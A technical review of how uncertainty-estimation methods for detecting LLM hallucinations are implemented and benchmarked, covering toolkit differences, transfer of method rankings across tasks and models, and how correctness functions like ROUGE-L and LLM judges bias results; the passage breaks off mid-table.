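Semantic entropy exists in at least three forms across the toolkits. LM-Polygraph's default adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group. UQLM's black-box scorer uses only the size of each group. Bouchard and Chauhan chose group sizes partly because the version with probabilities has no upper limit and so doesn't convert neatly to a scale from 0 to 1. A white-box version, which CVS Health added to UQLM in November 2025, uses token probabilities. TruthTorchLM also lists semantic entropy as needing output probabilities.

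Including or excluding the graded answer changes the result even more. Suppose the model first answers "Eight" to the Sibelius question and then "Seven" in all five samples. The user sees the wrong answer, and its disagreement with the samples reveals the error.

| Method | Answers it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DegMat in LM-Polygraph | The samples only | Uncertainty 0, the most certain value |
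| Semantic negentropy in UQLM | The original and the samples | Confidence 0.75 |
| Non-contradiction in UQLM | The original against each sample | Confidence 0 |

All three methods measure agreement between repeated answers, but only non-contradiction detects the error. DegMat doesn't use the original answer. Semantic negentropy includes it but doesn't identify which of the six answers differs from the rest, so its score is 0.75 whether the wrong answer is the original or one of the samples. Each method measures something reasonable, but a benchmark result for one gives little information about the others.

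Perplexity is also calculated differently across toolkits. LM-Polygraph uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, while UncertaintyZoo apparently uses the probability of the correct label. UQLM computes CoCoA by multiplying the answer's probability by the answer's similarity to the samples. Chauhan and colleagues report that this version was never the top scorer in their tests.

The prompt can matter as much as the formula. According to omniuq, "verbalized confidence", which means asking a model for its confidence, gave an AUROC of 0.56 on GSM8K with a plain prompt and 0.91 when the model reasoned first and the package averaged the confidence over repeated answers.

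### What a developer's own test can establish

Within one toolkit, every method scores the same answers and is checked against the same grades, so a large gap between two methods in one column of a results table is probably real for that model and dataset. Results that go against the developers' interest are especially useful, such as the CVS Health team's reports that their ensemble lost on three of six datasets in the preprint and that ensembles of scorers that use a single answer barely help.

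omniuq's code can also be checked by reproducing published figures. With the original paper's models, its version of spectral uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.897 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.919 in the paper, which is good evidence that the code does roughly what the method's inventors intended. For P(True), omniuq reports 0.911 with a seven-billion-parameter model, against about 0.88 for a private model with 52 billion. Because the models differ, the similar scores don't confirm that the code is right.

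Claims about how many methods a toolkit covers are weaker. Wu and colleagues say that UncertaintyZoo covers far more methods than existing tools, but their comparison leaves out LM-Polygraph, whose journal article already listed as many methods as UncertaintyZoo has. They count 12 methods in UQLM, which has since doubled that number.

A toolkit's popularity doesn't prove its quality, but outside use does create a record that others can check. *DECK* (2026), a study that sorts hallucinations into types, used UQLM to compute 15 scores per answer from five samples, instead of the 10 or 15 samples that the developers used for UQLM's published figures. Its results therefore depend on UQLM's definitions of those scores and on the smaller number of samples.

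None of the three toolkits' papers runs another toolkit's code on its own answers, so their tests can't separate the quality of a method from the quality of its implementation. Running that comparison would take fairly little compute because UQLM can score answers that a user has already generated. Someone could give it the samples from an LM-Polygraph run and check whether methods with the same name in both toolkits rank the answers in the same order.

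## Changing the datasets, the models and the source of doubt

A developer who looks up an uncertainty method in a results table usually has a different model or different questions from those in the table. The table helps only if the methods rank much the same on the developer's own model and questions. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested this by running 46 methods from LM-Polygraph, with the suite's code unmodified, on four tasks and three models, which makes 12 panels. None of the team worked on LM-Polygraph, so they had no reason to favour any of its methods.

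### Four tasks, four kinds of error

The tasks test for hallucinations, which the team defines as statements that the model's evidence doesn't support. If the model works from a document, that document is the evidence, and even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the document doesn't support it. If the model answers from memory, the evidence is what it should have learned in training, and the team uses Wikipedia as a proxy for that.

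| Task | What the model does | What counts as an error | Errors: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Summarises a document, answers a question about it, or turns data into text | Human annotators marked at least one passage that the source contradicts or doesn't support | 67%, 62%, 57% |
| PreciseWikiQA | Answers a short factual question from memory | An LLM judge marks the answer incorrect | 86%, 93%, 87% |
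| LongWiki | Writes a long answer from memory | The answer makes too many unsupported claims or too few supported ones | 89%, 74%, 86% |
| NonExistentRefusal | Answers a question about something invented | The model plays along instead of declining | 94%, 96%, 83% |

RAGTruth comes with answers that people have already labelled, so the team had to reuse them. They fed each answer back through the model that had written it and read off the probability of every token. This works only for models whose answers are in the dataset, so the study uses Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2, all from 2023. For the other tasks, Llama 3.1 70B served as the LLM judge.

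The LongWiki label depends on both the accuracy and the number of claims in an answer. The judge checks each claim against Wikipedia passages, and the score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims out of a quota of 32. An answer with ten claims, all of them correct, scores 0.476, just under the cut-off of 0.5, so it counts as an error.

These models are usually wrong. Llama 2 7B declined only 72 of the 2,000 questions about invented things, so every AUROC for that panel depends on how a method scored those 72 responses.

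### How much of a ranking carries over

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. Take every pair of methods and check whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs switch, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose four methods rank A, B, C, D on one dataset and B, A, D, C on another. Of the six pairs, A–B and C–D switch order and the other four keep it, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. The share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, here 67 percent.

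| What changes | What stays fixed | Average tau | Pairs of methods in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Model | 0.09 to 0.13 | 54.5% to 56.5% |
| Model | LongWiki | 0.71 | 85.5% |
| Model | PreciseWikiQA | 0.66 | 83% |
| Model | RAGTruth | 0.34 | 67% |
| Model | NonExistentRefusal | 0.30 | 65% |

Even with the same model, choosing between two methods for a new task based on which did better on another of these tasks is right barely more often than a coin toss. Keeping the task and changing the model preserves much more of the ranking for long and short answers from memory, and noticeably less for the other two tasks.

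Changing the task here also changes what counts as an error, the error rate and the length of the answers, so the low tau doesn't show that rankings differ greatly between two sets of trivia questions. In the original benchmark, DegMat led on both CoQA and TriviaQA, and the ensembles that Chauhan and colleagues trained on one dataset lost at most 0.03 in AUROC on a closely related one. The figures for a change of model probably overstate how well rankings carry over, since two of the three models belong to the Llama 2 family. On NonExistentRefusal, some of the reordering is noise, because the scores for Llama 2 7B have a standard deviation of up to 0.04 and many methods lie closer together than that.

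### Which methods held up

The table shows AUROC for selected methods, averaged over the three models, with the number of tokens in the answer as a baseline.

| Method | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| MSP | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Attention Score | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
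| DegMat | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Agnimo and colleagues conclude that CCP and CocoaMSP best combine a high average with a steady rank. CocoaMSP is the version of CoCoA that multiplies an MSP score by the answer's disagreement with the samples. CCP's lead is only 0.03, but it matters more than its size suggests because CCP's inventors didn't choose the tasks this time. MSP has nearly the same average and needs no extra computation. It also ranks the answers in much the same order as CCP and CocoaMSP, with correlations of at least 0.78, so using either of them instead often changes little.

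The best uncertainty methods reached only 0.75 on PreciseWikiQA. AlignScore reached 0.90 by checking how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, but it is not an uncertainty method because it uses a reference text.

DegMat tied for first on short answers but scored below chance on RAGTruth, where it got 0.29 with Mistral. The model's samples disagreed less on inputs where the stored answer had an error. This may be because RAGTruth mixes summaries, answers and descriptions of data. If the samples vary little for one kind of text, and annotators find many errors in that kind, DegMat will get the order backwards because of the kind of text rather than the individual answers.

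The density-based methods stayed at the bottom. The Mahalanobis distance and a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance were among the five worst methods in 10 of the 12 panels, and a third density-based method was in seven. The team suggests that a hallucinated answer is still typical of the model that wrote it, so its internal representation needn't look unusual. That would explain scores near 0.5, but not the 0.27 on RAGTruth, where reversing the method's scores would have given 0.73, more than any method in the table. Answer length may be part of the reason, because longer answers had more errors and an average over more tokens tends to lie closer to the overall average. Reversing the scores isn't a safe fix, though, because on invented things the distance got 0.18 with Llama 2 7B but 0.60 with Llama 2 13B.

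Scores on the same task can depend heavily on the model. On RAGTruth, MSP and CCP both had an AUROC of 0.76 with Mistral, but only 0.63 and 0.58 with Llama 2 13B. Answer length alone scored 0.75 with Llama 2 13B, higher than the best uncertainty method, Attention Score, at 0.69. Answer length is therefore a useful first baseline when testing uncertainty methods on long answers.

### Length, judge and type of hallucination

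Answer length predicts errors on RAGTruth because longer answers have more chances to contain one. For Llama 2 13B, 27 percent of the answers in the shortest fifth had an error, against 85 percent in the longest. Agnimo and colleagues therefore scored the methods again within each fifth, where length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. With Mistral, MSP and CCP kept AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five groups, so they measure something besides length for that model, but with both Llama models their AUROCs were near or below chance in every group. Agnimo and colleagues couldn't run this check on LongWiki because nearly every answer reached the length limit (99.45 percent for Llama 2 13B).

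Replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge made little difference to the rankings, which correlated at 0.91 or more with the original ones in all nine panels that use a judge. The error labels were less stable. On Mistral's long answers, the two judges agreed on only 72 percent of them. Nobody compared either judge with human graders for this study.

RAGTruth's annotators also recorded whether a passage contradicts the source or adds information that the source doesn't contain. When methods were judged on detecting whether an answer had any such passage, their rankings for the two types of error correlated at 0.93 for Mistral and 0.85 for Llama 2 13B, but only 0.61 for Llama 2 7B. When the team instead measured the share of the answer affected, the PRR rankings for the two types correlated negatively for all three models, and none of the five best methods for contradictions was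 among the five best for added information. Another way of scoring the same data gave a positive correlation, so the reversal isn't settled. The results do suggest that finding answers with an error and finding the worst answers can require different methods.

The biggest limitation is that the models are old. They answered only 7 to 13 percent of PreciseWikiQA's questions correctly, so a method's AUROC there measures how well it picks out a few correct answers, whereas with a current model it would measure how well the method picks out a few wrong ones. The team names testing larger and more recent models as the next step.

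### Questions with several answers, and questions with none

Most benchmark questions have one right answer, so if a model's samples disagree, at least some of them are wrong. This does not follow when a question has several right answers or is too vague to have any.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) isolated these cases in *Why Don't You Know?* by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. GPT-5 rewrote questions that came with a list of valid answers, and graduate students checked and corrected the results.

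- **One answer.** The question has enough detail to leave a single correct answer. Doubt can come only from gaps in the model's knowledge.
- **Several answers.** Any item on the list is correct, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
- **Ambiguous.** The one-answer version loses a key detail. In an example from the team's instructions to GPT-5, a question about the first football club to win three named European cups becomes one about the first to win "all three of those tournaments". The right response is to ask which tournaments.

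The team ran 16 methods from LM-Polygraph on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human grader on at least 98 percent of a sample of each type. The table gives PRR averaged over the five models. The team stopped discarding at 75 percent of the answers, so these figures aren't directly comparable with PRRs from other papers.

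| Method | One answer | Several answers | One answer + ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| MSP | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| DegMat | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Semantic density measures how much probability lies on samples that mean about the same as the graded answer. Monte Carlo sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability of the samples. Every method did worse when doubt had another source, and their ranking changed. On questions with several valid answers, semantic density fell from first to eleventh of 16, and verbalized confidence fell from second to last. When all three types of question were mixed, MSP scored within about 0.01 of the best method.

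Uncertainty scores rise when a question has several valid answers. Suppose a model is asked to name a desert animal and is equally likely to name any of the eight it knows. Whichever one it names, MSP gives an uncertainty of 0.875, and semantic entropy over many samples approaches ln 8, or 2.08 nats. Both scores suggest strong doubt, but every answer the model might give is correct, so a system that withholds uncertain answers would withhold a good one.

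Ambiguity has the opposite effect. The model picks one reading of the question and answers it fluently, often giving the same answer in every sample. Goloburda and colleagues found that Gemma's uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for wrong answers to clear ones. A system would pass these answers on to the user when it should ask what the user meant. A single number can't separate the two cases. Adjusting a method to assign less uncertainty to varied answers would not help it detect vague questions.

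The models almost never asked for clarification. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.5 percent of ambiguous cases, Qwen in 0.7 percent and the other three in none. The team describes the responses as answers without special instructions, but the prompt told the models to answer in one sentence and provide only the answer, which discourages asking a question. A chatbot with an ordinary prompt might ask more often, so the results may not apply to it.

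PRR also falls much more for some models than for others when questions have several answers. For the three smallest models, MSP's PRR averaged 0.57 on one-answer questions and 0.53 on questions with several answers. The averages in the table imply that for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 together, it fell from about 0.60 to about 0.24. That would make sense, since a model that knows every correct answer has little doubt except about which one to name. It would also mean that the problem grows as models improve. But the evidence is thin, because strong models make few errors to rank. GPT-4.1 got 28 one-answer questions wrong and 44 of those with several answers.

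How well it worked to ask the model for its confidence also depended heavily on the model. On one-answer questions, the PRR was 0.43 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.86 with GPT-4.1. The study did not include models that reason before they answer.

### Why agreement can't reveal ignorance

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give a mathematical reason for the failure with several valid answers. They compare the model's probabilities over distinct meanings, $p$, with a true distribution over the correct answers, $p^*$, and split the total uncertainty in two:

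$$\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \log p_i}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \log p^*_i}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \log \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the spread that belongs to the question itself, and no amount of knowledge removes it. The epistemic part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, which shows whether the model knows the subject.

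If only one answer is correct, aleatoric uncertainty is zero and epistemic uncertainty is −log of the probability that the model gives to that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much on the right answer, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy doesn't guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong, but a model with a low average error can't be confidently wrong very often. This explains why methods based on agreement do well on datasets like TriviaQA.

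The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several correct answers. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between three answers, so its entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The epistemic uncertainty is also 1.10 nats if exactly one answer is correct, but zero if all three are equally correct. The model's output is identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the output distribution can distinguish them. The paper proves this for any number of answers and any such formula, and shows that ensembles of models have a similar problem.

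To test this on real questions, the team needed the true distribution of answers to each question, so they counted how often each valid answer appears together with the question's key terms in English Wikipedia. A second model checked that the passage states the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. This produced two datasets, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553.

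They then computed the concordance, which is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. It works like AUROC for continuous quantities, so random scores would get 0.5. The ranges cover Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
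| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| MSP | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble of the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the methods as close to random on ambiguous data. This fits the results on MAQA*, but on AmbigQA* some methods still do usefully better than chance. Scores also fall as a question's answers become more evenly spread, and several methods do worse than chance on the most ambiguous questions. Iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several answers, did no better than semantic entropy.

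The study judges models by a stricter standard than most users would. A model that answers "heat" 98 percent of the time and gives "fuel" and "oxygen" 1 percent each has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.91 nats on the fire-triangle question, although all its answers are correct. The study treats this model as badly mistaken because it doesn't reproduce Wikipedia's proportions. The team acknowledges that nobody has shown that language models approach such proportions even with unlimited data. Goloburda and colleagues accept any answer on the list, which is closer to what a user wants, and under that rule most methods kept a PRR of around 0.4. The proof still holds, but how much the problem matters in practice depends on whether a system needs a correct answer or a model with the right probabilities.

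### Thresholds, prompts and long answers

A method can still rank answers well on new questions and fail in use. A working system rejects answers that score above a threshold, which has to be set on earlier data. AUROC and PRR don't test this step. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tests it for 19 methods on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini.

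They set thresholds on 500 labelled answers and applied them to 1,000 new ones. If a threshold should catch 80 percent of the wrong answers but catches 65 percent on the new data, the gap is 0.15. Average recall error is the average gap over all targets from 0 to 100 percent. In the table, the new data are always TriviaQA, and only the source of the threshold changes. Each cell lists Llama first and GPT-4o-mini second.

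| Method | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.035 / 0.050 | 0.025 / 0.046 | 0.077 / 0.040 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 / 0.060 | 0.065 / 0.029 | 0.073 / 0.045 |
| Eccentricity | 0.040 / 0.057 | 0.037 / 0.049 | 0.069 / 0.050 |
| DegMat | 0.041 / 0.051 | 0.033 / 0.051 | 0.169 / 0.142 |
| LARS | 0.035 / 0.048 | 0.117 / 0.125 | 0.130 / 0.289 |
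| P(True) | 0.035 / 0.123 | 0.087 / 0.163 | 0.255 / 0.200 |

Thresholds from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, mostly transferred well. With GPT-4o-mini, 10 of 16 methods had a smaller error with them than with thresholds from TriviaQA itself, which suggests that differences of about 0.02 are noise. Thresholds from school mathematics were much worse for many methods. Only four methods kept their error below 0.10 throughout: MARS, semantic entropy and two versions of Eccentricity. LARS, the best method on trivia in TruthTorchLM's test, had the largest threshold error with GPT-4o-mini, 0.289, when a threshold from mathematics was applied to trivia, so the top-ranked method can be one of the riskiest to deploy without new labels.

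Bakman and colleagues also altered the prompts while keeping the questions the same. Adding three earlier questions and answers to the conversation made little difference to most methods' PRR, though Attention Score got worse. One or two typing errors hardly mattered either. An instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation lowered performance more, especially for token-probability methods on GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare sampled answers were less affected. The instruction for GPT-4o-mini came from an automated search for a prompt that would make the methods perform worse, so its effect is closer to a worst case than to that of an ordinary system prompt. But many products tell a model to sound confident, and a developer who adds such a line should retest the uncertainty method.

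The original benchmark left sample diversity methods out of its claim test. Bakman and colleagues found a way to use them on long answers. They split the answer into claims and, for each claim, have the model write a question that the claim answers. The model then answers that question, and an ordinary uncertainty method scores the new answer. If the new answer doesn't match the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

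This worked better than scoring each claim against the user's original request, and averaging over five questions per claim worked even better. Every method still had a lower PRR on biographies than on short questions, and a lower PRR again on a set of 38 varied topics. The test used 50 requests each for biographies and varied topics. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With five questions per claim and ten samples per question, a biography with 20 claims would need 1,000 sampled answers, and the questions must be generated too.

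The same study found that combining methods can help a developer who can't tell which one will carry over. It used 100 labelled answers from the target task to put all 19 scores on a common scale and combine them. A linear model matched or beat the best single method in all four combinations of model and dataset, with PRRs of 0.82, 0.77, 0.75 and 0.72 against 0.78, 0.77, 0.72 and 0.69. A plain average of the rescaled scores, which needs no correctness labels, gained 0.05 to 0.06 on trivia with GPT-4o-mini and matched the best method there with Llama, but did worse than the best method on mathematics with both models.

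## Scoring the same answers in different ways

A ranking of uncertainty methods can change with the correctness function used to grade the answers or the method used to combine results from many panels, even when the model, questions, answers and uncertainty scores stay the same. Every correctness function makes mistakes, and how those mistakes affect the ranking depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty scores.

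### Random grading errors

Suppose a correctness function mislabels each answer at random with probability $p$. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out what this does to AUROC. Let $A$ be the AUROC that perfect labels would give, and let right and wrong answers be equally common, so that any label is false with probability $p$. Take one answer labelled wrong and one labelled right:

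- Both labels are true with probability $(1-p)^2$. The answer labelled wrong then has the higher uncertainty with probability $A$.
- Both labels are false with probability $p^2$. The pair is back to front, so the probability is $1-A$.
- Exactly one label is false with probability $2p(1-p)$. The two answers are really of the same kind, so the probability is one half.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-p)^2 A + p^2 (1-A) + p(1-p) = A(1-2p) + p$$

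If one label in ten is false, an AUROC of $A = 0.80$ drops to 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74. An AUROC of 0.70 drops to 0.66, and one of 0.50 stays the same. Every AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order of the methods doesn't change in expectation.

PRR behaves the same way. Each average in its formula is a weighted sum of the grades, so random grading errors multiply a method's lead over random discarding by $1-2p$. If half the answers are right, the oracle's lead doesn't change, and a PRR of 0.60 becomes 0.48 at $p = 0.1$.

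The AUROC formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, give a version for any mix. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

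Suppose a strong model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the correctness function again mislabels one answer in ten. It marks 90 right answers as wrong and 10 wrong answers as right. Half of the 180 answers it labels wrong are actually right, so $b$ is 0.5, while $a$ is 0.99. An AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.65, and a lead of 0.05 over another method shrinks to 0.024, which can easily be reversed by chance on a few hundred answers. The same grader therefore distorts a benchmark more when the model is strong than when it is right half the time.

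The effect of labeling errors depends on their position in the ranking as well as their number. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the same average shift as the first formula but reports a much larger worst case. If a method ranks 50 right and 50 wrong answers perfectly, ten random labeling errors lower its AUROC from 1.00 to about 0.90. If the errors instead fall on the five most certain right answers and the five most uncertain wrong ones, it drops to 0.81.

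### Errors that share a cause with the score

Suppose that a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each are right. Length is unrelated to correctness, so a method that only counts words has a true AUROC of 0.50. But if a flawed correctness function marks every long answer wrong, all the answers labelled right are short and two-thirds of those labelled wrong are long, which raises the method's measured AUROC to 0.83.

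A better method, with a true AUROC of 0.80 for answers of any length, falls to 0.70 because it gives low uncertainty to the 25 long, correct answers that the scoring function marked wrong. If the function had made 25 errors at random instead, the better method would have scored about 0.65 and the other about 0.50, which ranks them correctly.

Santilli and colleagues prove that a method's AUROC comes out too high if the correctness function tends to pass answers by mistake when the method is confident about them, and too low if it tends to fail them by mistake. Neither the method nor the correctness function uses the other's output, so the link between the method's confidence and the function's mistakes must come from something that affects both, such as length or unusual wording.

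ROUGE-L, the most common word-overlap measure, responds strongly to length. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the answer. Most papers use the F1 score, which combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

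*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replies with a 12-word sentence ending in "1813", and the reference answer is just "1813". Recall is 1 and precision is 1/12, so F1 is 0.15, and this correct answer counts as wrong under the common cut-off of 0.3. The wrong answer "23 episodes" has an F1 of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it counts as right.

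When the reference is a single word, an F1 cut-off limits how long a correct answer can be. A correct answer of $L$ words has an F1 of $2/(L+1)$, so a cut-off of 0.3 accepts correct answers of up to five words. A cut-off of 0.7, which some papers use, accepts only the reference word itself, while 0.1 accepts correct answers of up to 19 words. Chen and colleagues also found that changing the cut-off made the ranking of uncertainty methods unstable.

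| Correctness function | How it grades | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, F1 | Words shared in order, relative to the length of both texts | Fails long correct answers |
| ROUGE-L, recall | Share of the reference's words found in order in the answer | Passes an answer that lists several guesses |
| ROUGE-2 and BLEU | Shared sequences of two words, or of up to four | Common code gives zero if either text is too short |
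| BERTScore and SentenceBERT | Similarity of the texts' internal representations | Very sensitive to the cut-off |
| AlignScore | A trained model checks whether the texts support each other | Studies disagree about its reliability |
| LLM judge | A general model follows written instructions | Varies with the model and the instructions |

ROUGE-2 and BLEU are poorly suited to scoring trivia answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most reference answers have only one or two words, so the widely used code for BLEU, which needs at least four words, can give a perfect answer a score of zero.

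### Length under seven correctness functions

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of correctness function affects comparisons of uncertainty methods. They used eight methods, four question-answering datasets and four models with about seven billion parameters each, and varied only the correctness function, trying seven. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, and F1 is a poor measure of correctness for such answers.

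The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness function. MSP, perplexity and probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) changed rank the most. Answer length, included as a baseline, was competitive with the uncertainty methods under the word-overlap and similarity measures but ranked last under AlignScore and an LLM judge, Qwen 2.5 72B.

To find out which ranking to believe, the team had four people grade each of 450 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. AlignScore and the LLM judge agreed best with the people, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear. These three also produced more similar rankings. This is good evidence for AlignScore and the judge on short factual answers, but it comes from only one model. The graders also compared each answer with the reference and were told to ignore their own knowledge,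 so any mistakes in the references carry over to their grades.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may explain why MSP ranked so high in *LM-Polygraph* (2023). MSP rates long answers as more uncertain, and ROUGE-L marks them wrong. Their explanation fits later results on CoQA, where DegMat overtook MSP after AlignScore replaced ROUGE-L, though the models also changed.

Ielanskyi and colleagues are less favourable to AlignScore, which in their tests always ranked the uncertainty methods differently from every other correctness function, including the LLM judges. They used its default settings and the smaller of its models, and they think adjustments might help. This disagreement affects LM-Polygraph's journal results, which rely mostly on AlignScore. The translation results changed when COMET was used instead.

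Researchers can remove a shared cause by balancing it across the groups they compare. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, matches answers with and without errors so that both groups have similar lengths. After matching, length alone has an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Matching reduces the data to between 746 and 2,208 answers per combination, and it removes only the causes that the researchers measured.

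### The illusion of progress

Janiak and colleagues ran a similar comparison on about 11,600 questions from three datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They graded every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets, for prompts without worked examples.

| Method | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
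|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore measures how much the internal representations of sampled answers differ, and eRank measures how spread out the representations of a single answer are. Answer length beats every uncertainty method on both models when answers are scored with ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy comes first on both when the judge scores them. The team, which had adapted eRank for this task, reports that it looked promising under ROUGE-L but failed under the judge, so a team that used only ROUGE-L might have published it as an advance.

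The paper's headline figure is a 45.9 percent drop in AUROC, for perplexity with Mistral on the Natural Questions dataset (NQ-Open). The AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a drop of 31 percent, but the paper divides by the lower score. Since chance is 0.5, perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

ROUGE-L and the judge also gave very different accuracies for the models. On the same NQ-Open answers from Mistral, accuracy was 7.8 percent under ROUGE-L and 39.0 percent under the judge, so the two disagreed on at least 31 percent of the answers. Adding five worked examples to the prompt made the answers shorter and closer in form to the references. The accuracy gap then narrowed to 15 points, and the AUROCs for Llama were nearly the same under both. The examples did not solve the problem, though, because the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral still fell from 0.777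 under ROUGE-L to 0.635 under the judge.

In another experiment, the team repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. Four repeats raised an AUROC under ROUGE-L from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, although the repeats added no information.

Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.72 between the judge and the human graders and 0.14 between ROUGE-L and the human graders. The team picked cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't measure how often either is right on ordinary answers, but they are good evidence that the judge is usually right when the two conflict.

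Unlike Santilli and colleagues, Janiak and colleagues found that answer length stayed fairly competitive even under the judge. With worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.713 with Mistral, against 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. The prompts may explain the difference. They asked for answers that were as brief as possible, and a refusal, which Janiak and colleagues counted as an error, is usually longer than a one-word answer. With worked examples, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. Length may therefore have been a signal of refusals more than of false statements.

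Datasets that come with ready-made right and wrong answers have a related problem. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models and 6 such datasets. A simple measure of text similarity, with no access to the models, scored almost perfectly on some widely used datasets because of how their builders had made the answers. Under controlled conditions, most established methods performed near chance. The consistent exceptions were SAPLMA and the paper's own method, DRIFT, which both learn from labelled answers.

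### Choosing a favourable grader

Researchers who try several correctness functions can report the one that suits their method. To measure how much this could help, Ielanskyi and colleagues first counted how often each of 14 methods ranked among the top three on their question-answering panels, using the average over many LLM judges as the reference. Then they searched for the correctness function and settings that gave each method its best result.

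| Method | Top-three rate, average of judges | Top-three rate, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
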